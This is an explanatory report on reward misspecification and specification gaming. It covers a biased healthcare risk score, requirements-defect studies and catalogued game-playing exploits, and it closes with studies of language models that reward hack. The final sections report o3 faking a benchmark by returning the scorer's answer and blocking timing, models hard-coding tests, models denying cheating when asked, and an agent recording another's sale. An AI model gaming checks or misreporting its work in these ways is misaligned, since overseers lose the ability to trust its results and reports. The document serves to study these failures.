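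In terms of the three sets, the developers wanted the score to cover the sickest patients and presumably predicted that it would, but it covered the most expensive patients and missed people who were ill but had received less care. The two groups already differed in the ordinary records, so the error arose without an optimiser searching for a loophole. The case resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional form, in which a measure has causes unrelated to the goal, except that the error here varied with race and did not average out. Misjudged coverage is also only part of the failure. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme aimed partly to reduce costs, and for that aim the score covered the right patients. On that reading, the developers left out fairness.

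Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the same data to see how much the choice of target mattered. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% for active chronic conditions. Measures of overall performance differed much less.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer to replace cost with an index that combined health and cost, leaving the model's inputs and training process unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

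Later work has made this kind of error easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that compares possible targets using only 1,024 patient records, although someone must first suggest the targets. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, audited public synthetic data from the Obermeyer study after converting the score into a prediction of illness. They detected no overall error because the score predicted too little illness in the sickest third of records and too much in the rest, and the two errors cancelled out. Black patients were over-represented in the sickest third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it.

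### Results with language models

Pan and colleagues' policies were small networks that learned each task from its reward. Studies from 2026 find the same split between proxy and goal in language models trained on flawed rewards. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models against an incomplete set of tests that a program could pass without solving the problem. For example, a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, including the right answer. The pass rate on these tests climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models that handle both images and text, at four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Across several reward designs and sizes, the gains in proxy reward came disproportionately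 from answers that the true measure rejected.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, such as single database commands. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, which the written task description also required. Whichever model they were built on, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. A developer who took the visible results as proof that the program worked would have badly misjudged what those tests covered.

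Stronger models had smaller gaps, the opposite of Pan and colleagues' main result. One likely reason is that these agents had a written description of the task as well as a score, and stronger models made better use of the description. The two studies also use different measures. Zhao and colleagues count any gap as reward hacking, but a weak model may fail the hidden tests because it cannot get the parts of a large program to work together.

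Even the strongest models had a gap. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. Interactions between features multiply faster than the tests do, as with the pairs of tools in Wang and Huang's model. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse as the search went on.

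## How to tell which failure occurred

After a bad result, an investigator can usually find out what the system did and what reward it earned, and people can often agree on how bad the result was. These facts are not enough to tell an omitted value from misjudged coverage. Let U be the true utility of each case, R the reward the specification gives it, and D = U − R the error. The investigator can call D a missing feature, because adding it to the reward gives R + D = U. But the investigator can equally well replace any existing term t in the reward with t + D. The reward again equals U, but now the fault seems to lie in t, which gave the wrong score wherever D is not zero.

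The two corrected rewards agree in every possible case, so no further observation of the system could provide evidence for one description over the other. Training slides on software failures from NASA (2022) partly acknowledge this problem, noting briefly that "many errors can be discussed as 'missing' requirements".

### One log, two diagnoses

Suppose a hospital robot brings patients their breakfast and earns 10 points whenever a tray passes through the right doorway. This is its record for 100 deliveries:

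| Result | Deliveries | Reward each | True utility each | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tray on table, patient awake | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tray on floor, patient awake | 12 | 10 | 0 | −120 |
| Tray on table, patient woken | 8 | 10 | 4 | −48 |

The robot earns 1,000 points for work worth 832. One way to correct the reward is to add two features, a penalty of 10 points for using the floor and a penalty of 6 for waking someone. Another is to redefine "delivered" so that it gives 10, 0 and 4 points in the three cases. Either correction brings the total to 832.

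Now suppose a nurse wrote the reward. She assumed any tray that got through the door would end up on the table. She knew the robot would start its round at six, when some patients are asleep, but did not think about their sleep. In her case, 120 points of the shortfall come from misjudged coverage and 48 from an omitted value.

If an engineer wrote the same reward, the diagnosis could be the reverse. He might know that the robot's arm could not reach every table and that some trays would go on the floor, but not think about hygiene. He might also assume that everyone would be awake by six. Both authors care about hygiene and sleep, and the reward, the log and the true utilities are identical, so the diagnoses differ only because the authors predicted and overlooked different things.

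### A definition that ignores the cause

Subtracting R from U requires a common scale. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement by looking only at how two reward functions rank policies. It calls the two functions hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. If there is no such pair, switching to a policy with higher expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

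Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. They simplify its true reward in two ways, by dropping rooms and by ignoring differences in how much each room matters. The values below are in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

| Simplification | True values | Proxy values | Difference | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the kitchen | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | No |
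| Drop the bedroom and kitchen | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | Yes |
| Ignore small differences | 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | No |
| Ignore larger differences | 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0.5, 2 | Yes |

If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. In the last row, cleaning the attic and bedroom together scores 2 and cleaning only the kitchen scores 1, although the true values are 2.5 and 3. Either simplification can be harmless or hackable, and Skalse and colleagues apply the same criterion to both.

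Each simplification can also come from more than one kind of mistake. Someone who rewards only the attic may have forgotten the other rooms, or may have expected the robot to clean them on its way up. Someone who gives equal points to unequal rooms may simply have weighted them wrongly.

The harmless proxies in the table are safe only because the robot's plans involve no randomness. Suppose the kitchen is missing from the reward, and compare a robot that always cleans just the kitchen with one that cleans just the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing. Their proxy scores are 0 and 0.5, but their true values are 1 and 0.5, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher and is therefore hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot may use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of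 them gives every policy the same value.

Almost any flawed specification is therefore hackable in this sense, whichever mistake its author made. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They were asking when a proxy is safe to optimise, which did not require knowing what its author was thinking. Diagnosing a failure does require knowing this, and there are three practical ways to try to find out.

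### What the author recorded beforehand

The best evidence of what someone predicted is a record made before the result. The nurse's prediction was wrong if she wrote in her test plan that a tray on the floor would earn nothing, and the engineer's was right if he wrote in his notes that about one tray in eight would go on the floor.

Such notes are often missing, and an author who left a point out may have taken it for granted or never thought of it. Specifications written for people leave a lot unsaid. Lauesen and Vinter, in *Preventing Requirement Defects*, studied a product for locating sources of noise from the Danish company Brüel & Kjær. Before release, an inspection of the written requirements had predicted 84 problems with wrong, missing or ambiguous requirements. Lauesen and Vinter estimate that only about eight of these turned into reported defects. The developers had understood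 the intended meaning even where the text looked faulty.

Reports of unexpected behavior are more direct evidence. In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski examined reports that spacecraft staff file whenever software surprises them: 326 from tests of two Mars rovers and 189 critical reports from seven spacecraft in flight. Ninety of these led to a discovery about requirements. In 56 cases a requirement was missing or incomplete, and in the other 34 the software was right and the staff had misunderstood what it should do. For example, one tester expected a component to reject commands sent while it was off, but it carried them out when it restarted, as required.

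In terms of the three sets, the tester's P differed from E, while I and E agreed. Lutz and Mikulski's category of "requirements confusion" thus covers cases where the prediction was wrong but the specification wasn't. But testers and operators filed these reports, and they may not have written the requirements, so their surprise doesn't prove that whoever did would have been surprised too.

Even a clear record can mislead. Midas tested his wish on an apple and was delighted, so the only evidence from before dinner suggests that he was happy for the wish to cover food. But he presumably wasn't thinking of the apple as something to eat.

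### What the author would have said while drafting

Without a record, an investigator can ask how the author would have reacted to the case while still writing the specification. The investigator first imagines showing the author the case without comment. If the author would immediately say that it should not count, the failure is misjudged coverage. If the author would accept the case, the investigator then imagines pointing out the property that makes it bad. If the author would object only then, the author omitted a value. If the author would still have no view, the aim was unsettled.

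The nurse would have said that a tray left on the floor had not been delivered. She would have approved a tray delivered at six until somebody mentioned that the patient was asleep.

This test assumes that an intention can rule out a case the author never considered. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines that someone asks him to show some children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the person objects that they did not mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the person must have thought of excluding dice when making the request.

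The natural answer is no. The speaker presumably already thought that children should not gamble, and would have said so if anyone had suggested it. If so, P must include both the predictions the author consciously made and what the author took for granted, such as that nobody would respond to the request by teaching children to bet.

A sceptic could reply that the speaker decides only on seeing the dice and then treats that decision as part of the original order. This is hard to believe about gambling, because the speaker's earlier conduct around children would probably show what they thought of it. It is more plausible for a borderline case such as poker played for matchsticks, about which the speaker may have had no opinion. In that case, a speaker who says "I didn't mean that" is announcing a new decision. Evidence from before the event can help distinguish an earlier intention from a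 new decision, and it also meets Großmann's condition that the intention be fixed independently of the outcome.

The wording of the question is another problem. Asking the nurse about "a tray on the floor" draws her attention to the floor, but asking about "a tray in room 12" may not tell her enough to object. The investigator has to describe the case fully without hinting at what is wrong with it, but if the author overlooked a value, any mention of the relevant property may be a hint.

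### Hindsight

The author usually knows what went wrong by the time anyone asks, and people who know that something happened tend to see it as more predictable than it was. This is called hindsight bias. A nurse who has read complaints from tired patients may sincerely believe that she would have rejected a six o'clock round as soon as she saw it. Her answer would make an omitted value look like misjudged coverage. An author who has since formed a view on a new kind of case may also forget that they once had none, and so report an unsettled aim as an omitted value.

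Investigators have the same difficulty. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop reviewed 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace, and judged that extra code could have prevented 22 of them (40%). Prokop also judged that in nine incidents the project could not reasonably have known about the problem in advance. Prokop describes both judgements as subjective and notes that it is much easier to know what code to add after a mishap than before.

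In one incident, the computers on F-22 fighters crashed in 2007 when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. Prokop wonders whether anyone should have written a requirement about the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the error, but the paper still classes the problem as knowable. It classes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software responded to faulty sensor input, among the nine incidents that were not knowable. Another reviewer could easily disagree, because sensors are known to fail.

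### Whether the repair adds a feature or redraws a term

A third approach is to look for the smallest change that would make the specification adequate. If changing what an existing term covers is enough, that suggests misjudged coverage, whereas needing a feature that no term used suggests an omitted value. For the hospital robot, counting a delivery as complete at the table instead of the doorway fixes the problem of trays left on the floor. Letting patients sleep requires information about who is asleep, which the old reward never used.

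This matches the diagnosis for the nurse, but it is wrong both times for the engineer. Any test based only on R and U gives the same result for both authors, so it can't replace evidence about what they thought. It still provides circumstantial evidence, because people tend to write terms for things they have in mind. An error at the edge of an existing term is therefore more likely to come from a wrong prediction than from a forgotten value.

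The answer also depends on which features are available. If the robot could detect a patient taking the tray from it, redefining a single term as "handed to the patient" would keep trays off the floor and give the robot no reward for leaving one beside a sleeping patient. Lawyers similarly dispute whether the type of gap in a statute depends on how one interprets it.

The two kinds of repair are easy to confuse, as requirements from a car-parts project show. In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski classified 588 defects in the requirements for a voltage converter that Bosch developed for hybrid cars. One requirement limited a voltage surge to a set allowance when the limit should have been the target voltage plus that allowance. They classified this requirement as incorrect, although the correction adds a missing term. Another requirement, about a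 cooling fan, lacked a marker restricting it to converters that have fans. They classified this one as incomplete, although the omission made it cover converters without fans.

Prokop's question about extra code gives similarly debatable results. The Mars Polar Lander shut down its engine too early because its software misinterpreted a signal as a landing. Prokop counts this as missing code, but the fault could also be a landing check that covered the wrong signals. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost after an unprotected number conversion overflowed. Prokop does not count that as missing code, although adding code to protect the conversion seems an obvious repair.

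The repair a team actually makes is even weaker evidence than the smallest adequate repair, because cost affects the team's choice. Lutz and Mikulski found that in 10 of their 56 cases of missing requirements, the team changed its operating procedures instead of the software. On one spacecraft, for instance, sending two streams of data at once caused a problem, so the team adopted a procedure for sending them one at a time. Changing a procedure avoids the expense and risk of updating software in flight, and Lutz and Mikulski think it may make sense for a short mission.

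### Counts of missing and incorrect requirements

Software engineers have long tried to count how often requirements are missing and how often they are wrong. In 1993 Robyn Lutz published a study of safety-related software errors found while testing two spacecraft, 87 from Voyager and 122 from Galileo. According to acolyer's (2017) summary, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz traced each program fault to a human error, and then to a flaw in the development process. About half the faults were functions that were present but behaved incorrectly. The main human error behind these faults was a failure to recognise or understand requirements, and missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind. The same error can therefore count as a wrong function in the program and a missing requirement in the specification.

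In the Bosch project, Langenfeld and colleagues found 205 incorrect requirements and 154 incomplete ones. Two people did the classification, and the team checked it by comparing judgements on 16 randomly chosen reports. The judgements agreed on 75% of the reports, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Langenfeld and colleagues call this moderately stable, though 16 reports is a small sample.

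They also tried to classify the human errors that had led to the defects, which is closer to what diagnosing the author's mistake requires. They gave up because different analysts got different results. They could tell, at least roughly, whether a text was incomplete or incorrect, but not what had gone wrong in its authors' thinking.

Lauesen and Vinter interviewed developers and traced 107 defect reports to 118 requirements that had been lost or distorted on the way to the programmers. Of these, 45 were missing. Based on the interviews, they divided these into 21 needs that somebody had recognised but developers had ignored or forgotten, and 24 that nobody had recognised. In nine other cases, developers had misunderstood how another company's software worked. Those nine look like wrong predictions, whereas many of the 45 look more like omissions. But the interviews took place after the product's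 release, when everyone knew about the defects.

Berry (2021), in *Distribution of Requirements Defects*, examined one company's list of 66 defects from projects that it had planned in advance in stages. Berry traced 61 of them to missing requirements. The share of missing requirements varies widely between these studies:

| Source | What it counted | Missing or incomplete | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
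| Langenfeld and colleagues | 588 defects in requirements | 154 | 26% |
| Lauesen and Vinter | 118 lost or distorted requirements | 45 | 38% |
| Lutz and Mikulski | 90 discoveries about requirements | 56 | 62% |
| Berry | 66 defects | 61 | 92% |

The projects were very different, which may explain much of the variation, but the definitions also differed greatly. Berry separates requirements that determine the scope of a product from those that follow once the scope is chosen. For example, a company that decides to build a cash machine has to handle withdrawals from an empty account, whether or not anyone writes that down. Of the 61 missing requirements, 51 were of this second kind, so the company had already made the decision that implied them. If someone had shown the developers a machine paying out from an empty account, they would surely have objected at once, so under the drafting test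 the omission would count as misjudged coverage.

None of these studies shows how often people who write AI rewards make each mistake, but they do suggest when to collect the evidence. Langenfeld and colleagues recommend noting a defect's type in the original report, because the person writing it already knows the type and reconstructing it later takes a lot of work. For a reward function, the time to collect evidence is even earlier, before the system runs, when its author can write down how a few sample cases should score and how they expect the function to score them. If the nurse had written that a tray on the floor should score 0 points and that she expected it to score 0, the first such tray to earn 10 would have proved her prediction wrong.

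## What the recorded cases of specification gaming show

AI researchers have long shared stories about systems that gamed their specifications, and some have collected them. Krakovna and colleagues had catalogued about 60 examples by 2020, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) put the number at over 70. A public copy of the catalogue, *Specification Gaming Examples*, gives a short description and a source for each case. Most descriptions cover what the system did but omit what its designers had expected, which is needed to diagnose the failure.

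*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap. It presents 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers, 16 of them new accounts from the scientists involved. Some describe successes, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. The accounts of failures often include enough detail to consider what the designers had expected, what they would have said while drafting, and how small a fix would have worked.

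### Cases where the designers described their expectations

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on that score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

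The researchers wrote that they had "assumed" the score "would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race". They wrote this after the fact, but their earlier decision to put the game in an internal benchmark for racing supports it, since that would have made little sense if they had expected boats that never finished to score highly. This makes the case one of misjudged coverage, though the repair test is less decisive because the designers could have either counted each target only once or added a reward for finishing. Dharna and colleagues note that the agent would probably not have circled forever on a course without the lagoon. On such a course, the researchers could have made the same assumption and never found out that it was wrong.

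The other team that plainly admitted a wrong forecast was Sumeet Batra's, which worked with a simulated humanoid robot. The standard walking task ends an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning more stable. Batra's team removed this cutoff and ran an algorithm that searches for as many different gaits as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. They expected zero contact to be impossible, because a walker has to put its feet down. "Or so we thought," they told Dharna and colleagues. The robot immediately fell over and moved along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

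The team had removed the cutoff to see what would happen, so the result was not a failure even though the prediction was wrong. Someone who made the same change but wanted the robot to walk would have misjudged coverage.

Peter Whidden was training an agent to play Pokémon Red, a long adventure game. He said he wanted it to explore, but did not forecast what it would do. His program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen was not close to any of them. The agent soon left the starting room, then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing new combinations. Whidden would have said at once that this was not exploration, so he misjudged coverage. The repair test gives the same result. He raised the threshold for counting a screen as new without adding a feature, and the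 agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

### Cases without a recorded forecast

In a 2017 experiment, people watched pairs of video clips of a robot claw and chose the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. Their choices determined the reward. The claw moved between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object when it wasn't. The evaluators knew what a grasp was and would have rejected this behaviour if they had seen it from the side. The researchers then added visual cues to make depth easier to judge. The failure was misjudged coverage, because the evaluators' approval covered clips that only looked right. It looks like an omitted value on the repair test alone, since the evaluators needed new information, but they used that information to answer the same question as before.

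The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II, with a separate learning agent controlling each soldier. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) says the goal is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward also counts damage and kills. Some enemy units have shields that regenerate when nobody is hitting them. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to kill these units, let their shields recover and then shot the shields down again. The designers knew that shields regenerate, since their paper mentions it, but apparently did not foresee how agents would exploit this. They wanted wins, so they would presumably have objected to the behaviour as soon as they saw it.

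NetHack is harder to diagnose. Winning this dungeon game requires fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Agents win so rarely that a reward for winning alone gives them nothing to learn from, so researchers often train them on the game's score, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and depth reached. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. The designers misjudged coverage if they expected high scores to go with progress, but they made a deliberate compromise if they foresaw some of this behavior and accepted it to get a usable reward. Dharna and colleagues do not quote anyone on what the designers expected.

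Bowen Baker and his colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. In early versions the playground had no boundary, so the hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Perhaps the designers took a boundary for granted, as children usually do, and would have said at once that running off was not hiding. But running away is also a natural way to avoid being found, and the designers may have had no view on it until they saw it ruin the game. In that case, they had not yet settled what they wanted.

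### Looking for omitted values

One catalogue entry is misjudged coverage under the drafting test, though it looks like an obvious omission, because anyone who saw its result would have objected immediately. A program that repairs software was given a faulty sorting program, and its evaluation checked only that the output was in sorted order, not what the output contained. The repair program made the sorting program turn a full list into an empty one, which counts as sorted. Krakovna and colleagues describe the Lego reward in both ways, writing that it is easy to miss a criterion and so make a specification too broad.

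*Specification Gaming Examples* describes a clearer omission, from a 1994 simulation of artificial life. Creatures needed energy to survive, but giving birth used none. One species hardly moved and mostly mated, producing children that it could eat or use as mates to produce more edible children. The rule covered births as its author would have predicted, but he overlooked that every newborn was also food that its parents could produce without using energy. He could have approved a long list of births without noticing anything wrong. He might still have objected on sight to a species that lived on its children, or simply found it interesting.

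The best-documented omission is in Dharna and colleagues' chapter on science. Researchers trained a controller to keep plasma stable in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor, by adjusting its magnetic coils. It succeeded for two seconds, and Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher, recalls that the physicists were in awe. But the controller had used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again.

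The reward covered stable plasma, as intended, but did not cover wear on the machine. An AI researcher could have looked at a list of the coils in use and seen nothing wrong until somebody mentioned the strain. The physicists would have objected on seeing the list, because they assumed nobody would use those coils that way. Whether this was an omitted value or misjudged coverage therefore depends partly on who counts as the reward's author.

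| Case | Verdict | Main evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Misjudged coverage | Stated assumption; choice of the game as a racing benchmark | Low |
| Pokémon | Misjudged coverage | Stated purpose; a new threshold was enough | Low |
| Robot claw | Misjudged coverage | Evaluators knew what a grasp was | Low |
| StarCraft shields | Misjudged coverage | Stated goal was to win | Some: no recorded forecast |
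| Sorting program | Misjudged coverage | An empty list is plainly not a repair | Some: no statement from the designers |
| Hide-and-seek | Misjudged coverage | Designers later enclosed the arena | High: the aim may have been unsettled |
| NetHack | Misjudged coverage | Camping does not lead to winning | High: may have been a known compromise |
| Humanoid | Neither | Wrong forecast, but no unwanted result | Low |
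| Artificial life | Omitted value | Births were free, and newborns were food | Some: the author's aim is unclear |
| Tokamak | Omitted value | Admiration first, then an objection to the strain | Some: depends on who counts as the author |

### Which repairs held

Two of the repairs clearly worked. One was Whidden's new threshold, and the other was in the tokamak project, where the team took the auxiliary coils away from the controller and retrained it. The new controller kept the plasma stable without straining the machine. Although the problem was an omitted value, the team did not have to add a measure of strain to the reward, because the controller no longer had the means to cause that strain.

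The evidence for the other repairs is weaker. The claw's designers wrote that the depth cues had addressed "this particular problem", but gave no figures. For CoastRunners, OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, using human feedback, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, but did not report trying any on the boat. It also warned that an inferred reward could be wrong. For example, an agent might learn from racing games that leaving the road matters little, and apply this where the stakes are higher. The catalogue lists no repair for the sorting program or the artificial-life simulation, and the humanoid did not need one.

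Baker's team added walls around the playground and a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won before these changes, and guess that the penalty was a backup. But the catalogue quotes Baker's team as saying that, without the penalty, hiders would "in rare cases" take a box and run endlessly, so the penalty may have mattered more than they suppose. The agents still found other loopholes. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner at just the right angle to force them out through the wall, so that the seekers could not use them. Seekers learned to stand on boxes and "surf" to the hiders' shelter.

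The StarCraft repair is the most doubtful. Dharna and colleagues write that the designers patched the shield exploit, but do not explain how. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), a paper on a simplified version of the challenge, describes the default reward. Agents earn 1 point for each unit of health or shield they remove, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. The program then rescales the total, which is meant to fall between 0 and 20, but Michalski and colleagues note that it can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate.

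Suppose that five enemy units have a combined 750 points of health and shields. Destroying them all earns 750 + 50 + 200 = 1,000 points, which becomes 20 after rescaling. If the agents let 100 shield points grow back and remove them again before winning, they earn 22. The designers' patch may have made this rare, but the agents still get a higher reward when they do it.

A reward for victory alone would remove this incentive, and Samvelyan and colleagues offer one as an option. But Jakob Foerster, another of the designers, recalls that in early experiments without the extra rewards, the agents ran out of the area where the simulator let them control their troops. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. The designers changed the boundary rules to stop this.

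Dharna and colleagues report no repair for camping in NetHack, but they describe a later experiment in which the agent instead had to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. It succeeded 40% of the time without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so monsters kept changing their appearance at random. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the program counted the task as complete. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole.

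### Flawed rewards and loose environments

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two categories. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent earns it through behaviour that fits the scoring rules but not the goal. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but glitches or gaps in the environment let the agent bypass the challenge. They write that the first generally calls for changing what earns a reward, while the second usually calls for fixing bugs or enforcing limits that the designers had left implicit. They call the boundary between the two "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment together specify the task.

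The line between the categories is fuzzy enough that the choice of repair can decide where a case belongs. Dharna and colleagues classify the StarCraft agents that left the battlefield as a case of a loose environment, because the designers changed the boundary rules. They add that if the designers had penalised the agents instead, the same behaviour would count as exploiting a flawed reward. Hide-and-seek could also have gone in either category, since Baker's team changed both the reward and the environment.

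Other cases are listed under categories that do not match how their designers repaired or explained them. The claw is listed under flawed rewards, although its designers repaired the problem by changing what the evaluators could see. A 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell is listed under loose environments. They used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a circuit that was supposed to generate its own steady signal, but the algorithm produced a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell partly blamed their scoring, which rewarded amplifiers even when the output was noise. They also noted that some radio signals were stable enough over the two-millisecond test to score well.

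This division, like Pan and colleagues' classes of faulty reward, describes the fault in the specification rather than the mistake that led to it, so it does not match the division between omitted values and misjudged coverage. Both of its categories consist largely of misjudged coverage. The cases a reward covers depend on what the environment makes possible, so a missing wall can widen its coverage as much as loose wording can. Krakovna and colleagues therefore treat the training environment as part of the task specification.

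### Why the proportions are not base rates

Misjudged coverage outnumbers omitted values by seven to two in the table of verdicts, but this ratio is weak evidence of how common each failure is. Dharna and colleagues selected anecdotes in which AI systems surprised researchers, and the catalogue grows partly through examples people submit on an online form. Misjudged coverage tends to surprise designers, but an omitted value may go unreported until someone points out the harm.

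A difference in reporting rates can distort the totals. Suppose designers make 50 mistakes of each kind, and people write up one in five cases of misjudged coverage but only one in fifty omitted values. The collection would then contain ten cases of misjudged coverage and one omitted value. A reader would conclude that 91% of the failures were misjudged coverage, when the true share was half.

Games also involve few values that a designer could omit. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* observed in 2023 that most clear examples of specification gaming came from toy environments, although it also found harmful ones in deployed systems, particularly involving bias and misinformation. The boat in CoastRunners can catch fire without hurting anyone, but a real boat trained on the same score could injure people. If its designer had thought only about finishing the race, they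 would have omitted people's safety as well as misjudged what the score covered.

An audit depends less on surprises, because the auditors look for faults. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a benchmark of program specifications written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Of 80 flawed reference specifications, 48 expressed the intended meaning incorrectly in Lean. Fifteen of the flawed specifications, for example, had "P and Q" where the writers meant "if P, then Q". These mistakes are closer to coding errors than to omitted values or misjudged coverage. The catalogue does include an example of this kind, in which a language model produced obscene text because a bug had reversed the sign of its reward.

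In specifications written by Anthropic's model Claude, by contrast, almost all the errors were errors of meaning, mostly missing constraints. This suggests that gaps in specifications are more common than collections of surprising stories indicate. But either failure could cause a missing constraint, as with the sorting program. The audit also relied on Claude to classify the causes of the errors, including errors in its own specifications.

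## Language models that understand the intent and still game the task

The agent in CoastRunners had no general knowledge of boats or races, so nobody could ask it whether the designers wanted it to circle in a lagoon. A language model can answer such a question, and its task usually comes as text, so an investigator can add the sentence that seems to be missing and run the task again.

These two steps help show whether the wording was at fault. If the added sentence stops the behaviour, the text had a gap, and if it doesn't, the cause lies elsewhere. Neither result shows which kind of mistake the author made, because the same sentence can fix either kind, as with the hospital robot's trays.

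### Asking the model what the user wanted

Both steps appear in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems. The study mainly concerns o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scorer compared the program's output with a known correct answer. The code o3 wrote found the answer the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and stopped the scorer from measuring the real running time.

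METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted.

METR then varied the prompt of a single task, ran o3 20 times with each version, and counted how often its first response described a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, to avoid cheating, or to avoid reward hacking made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, although METR thinks the model could probably tell the story was contrived.

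METR had also given its tasks to people, who earned more money for better scores, and it knows of only one case in which a person gamed a task the way the models did. The instructions were clear enough for people, so by this test the wording was not the main problem. Another explanation METR considers is that models may treat some tasks as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

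*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports on a test of five models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. All five cheated on cyber tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. A denial is therefore less informative than an admission, because a model that denies cheating may have misunderstood the task or may be answering falsely.

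### Adding the missing instruction

Other researchers have tried more specific instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its users do not want. In one, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter and has too few valid sales to meet its quota, but it can reach the quota by, for example, recording someone else's sale as its own. When the researchers explicitly told models not to use this kind of exploit, the rate of exploitation dropped to almost zero.

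Coding tasks gave a different result. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini. They changed the tests for existing programming problems so that no honest solution could pass, which makes any pass a sign of cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues independently built two similar settings, in which one test for each problem expects a wrong answer. They tried different wordings of the instructions and found that telling models not to hard-code answers to the tests reduced cheating only slightly.

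This may be because the request was still impossible, since the model had to pass every test without using the only method that would pass them all. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues therefore also tried letting models give up. In their data-entry setting, one of the task files is empty, and the grading code checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. The original prompt didn't cover what to do if a task was impossible, and models often invented an answer. Adding an instruction to skip any task they could not solve reduced the rate of invented answers to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. A similar option to give up worked less well in the coding settings.

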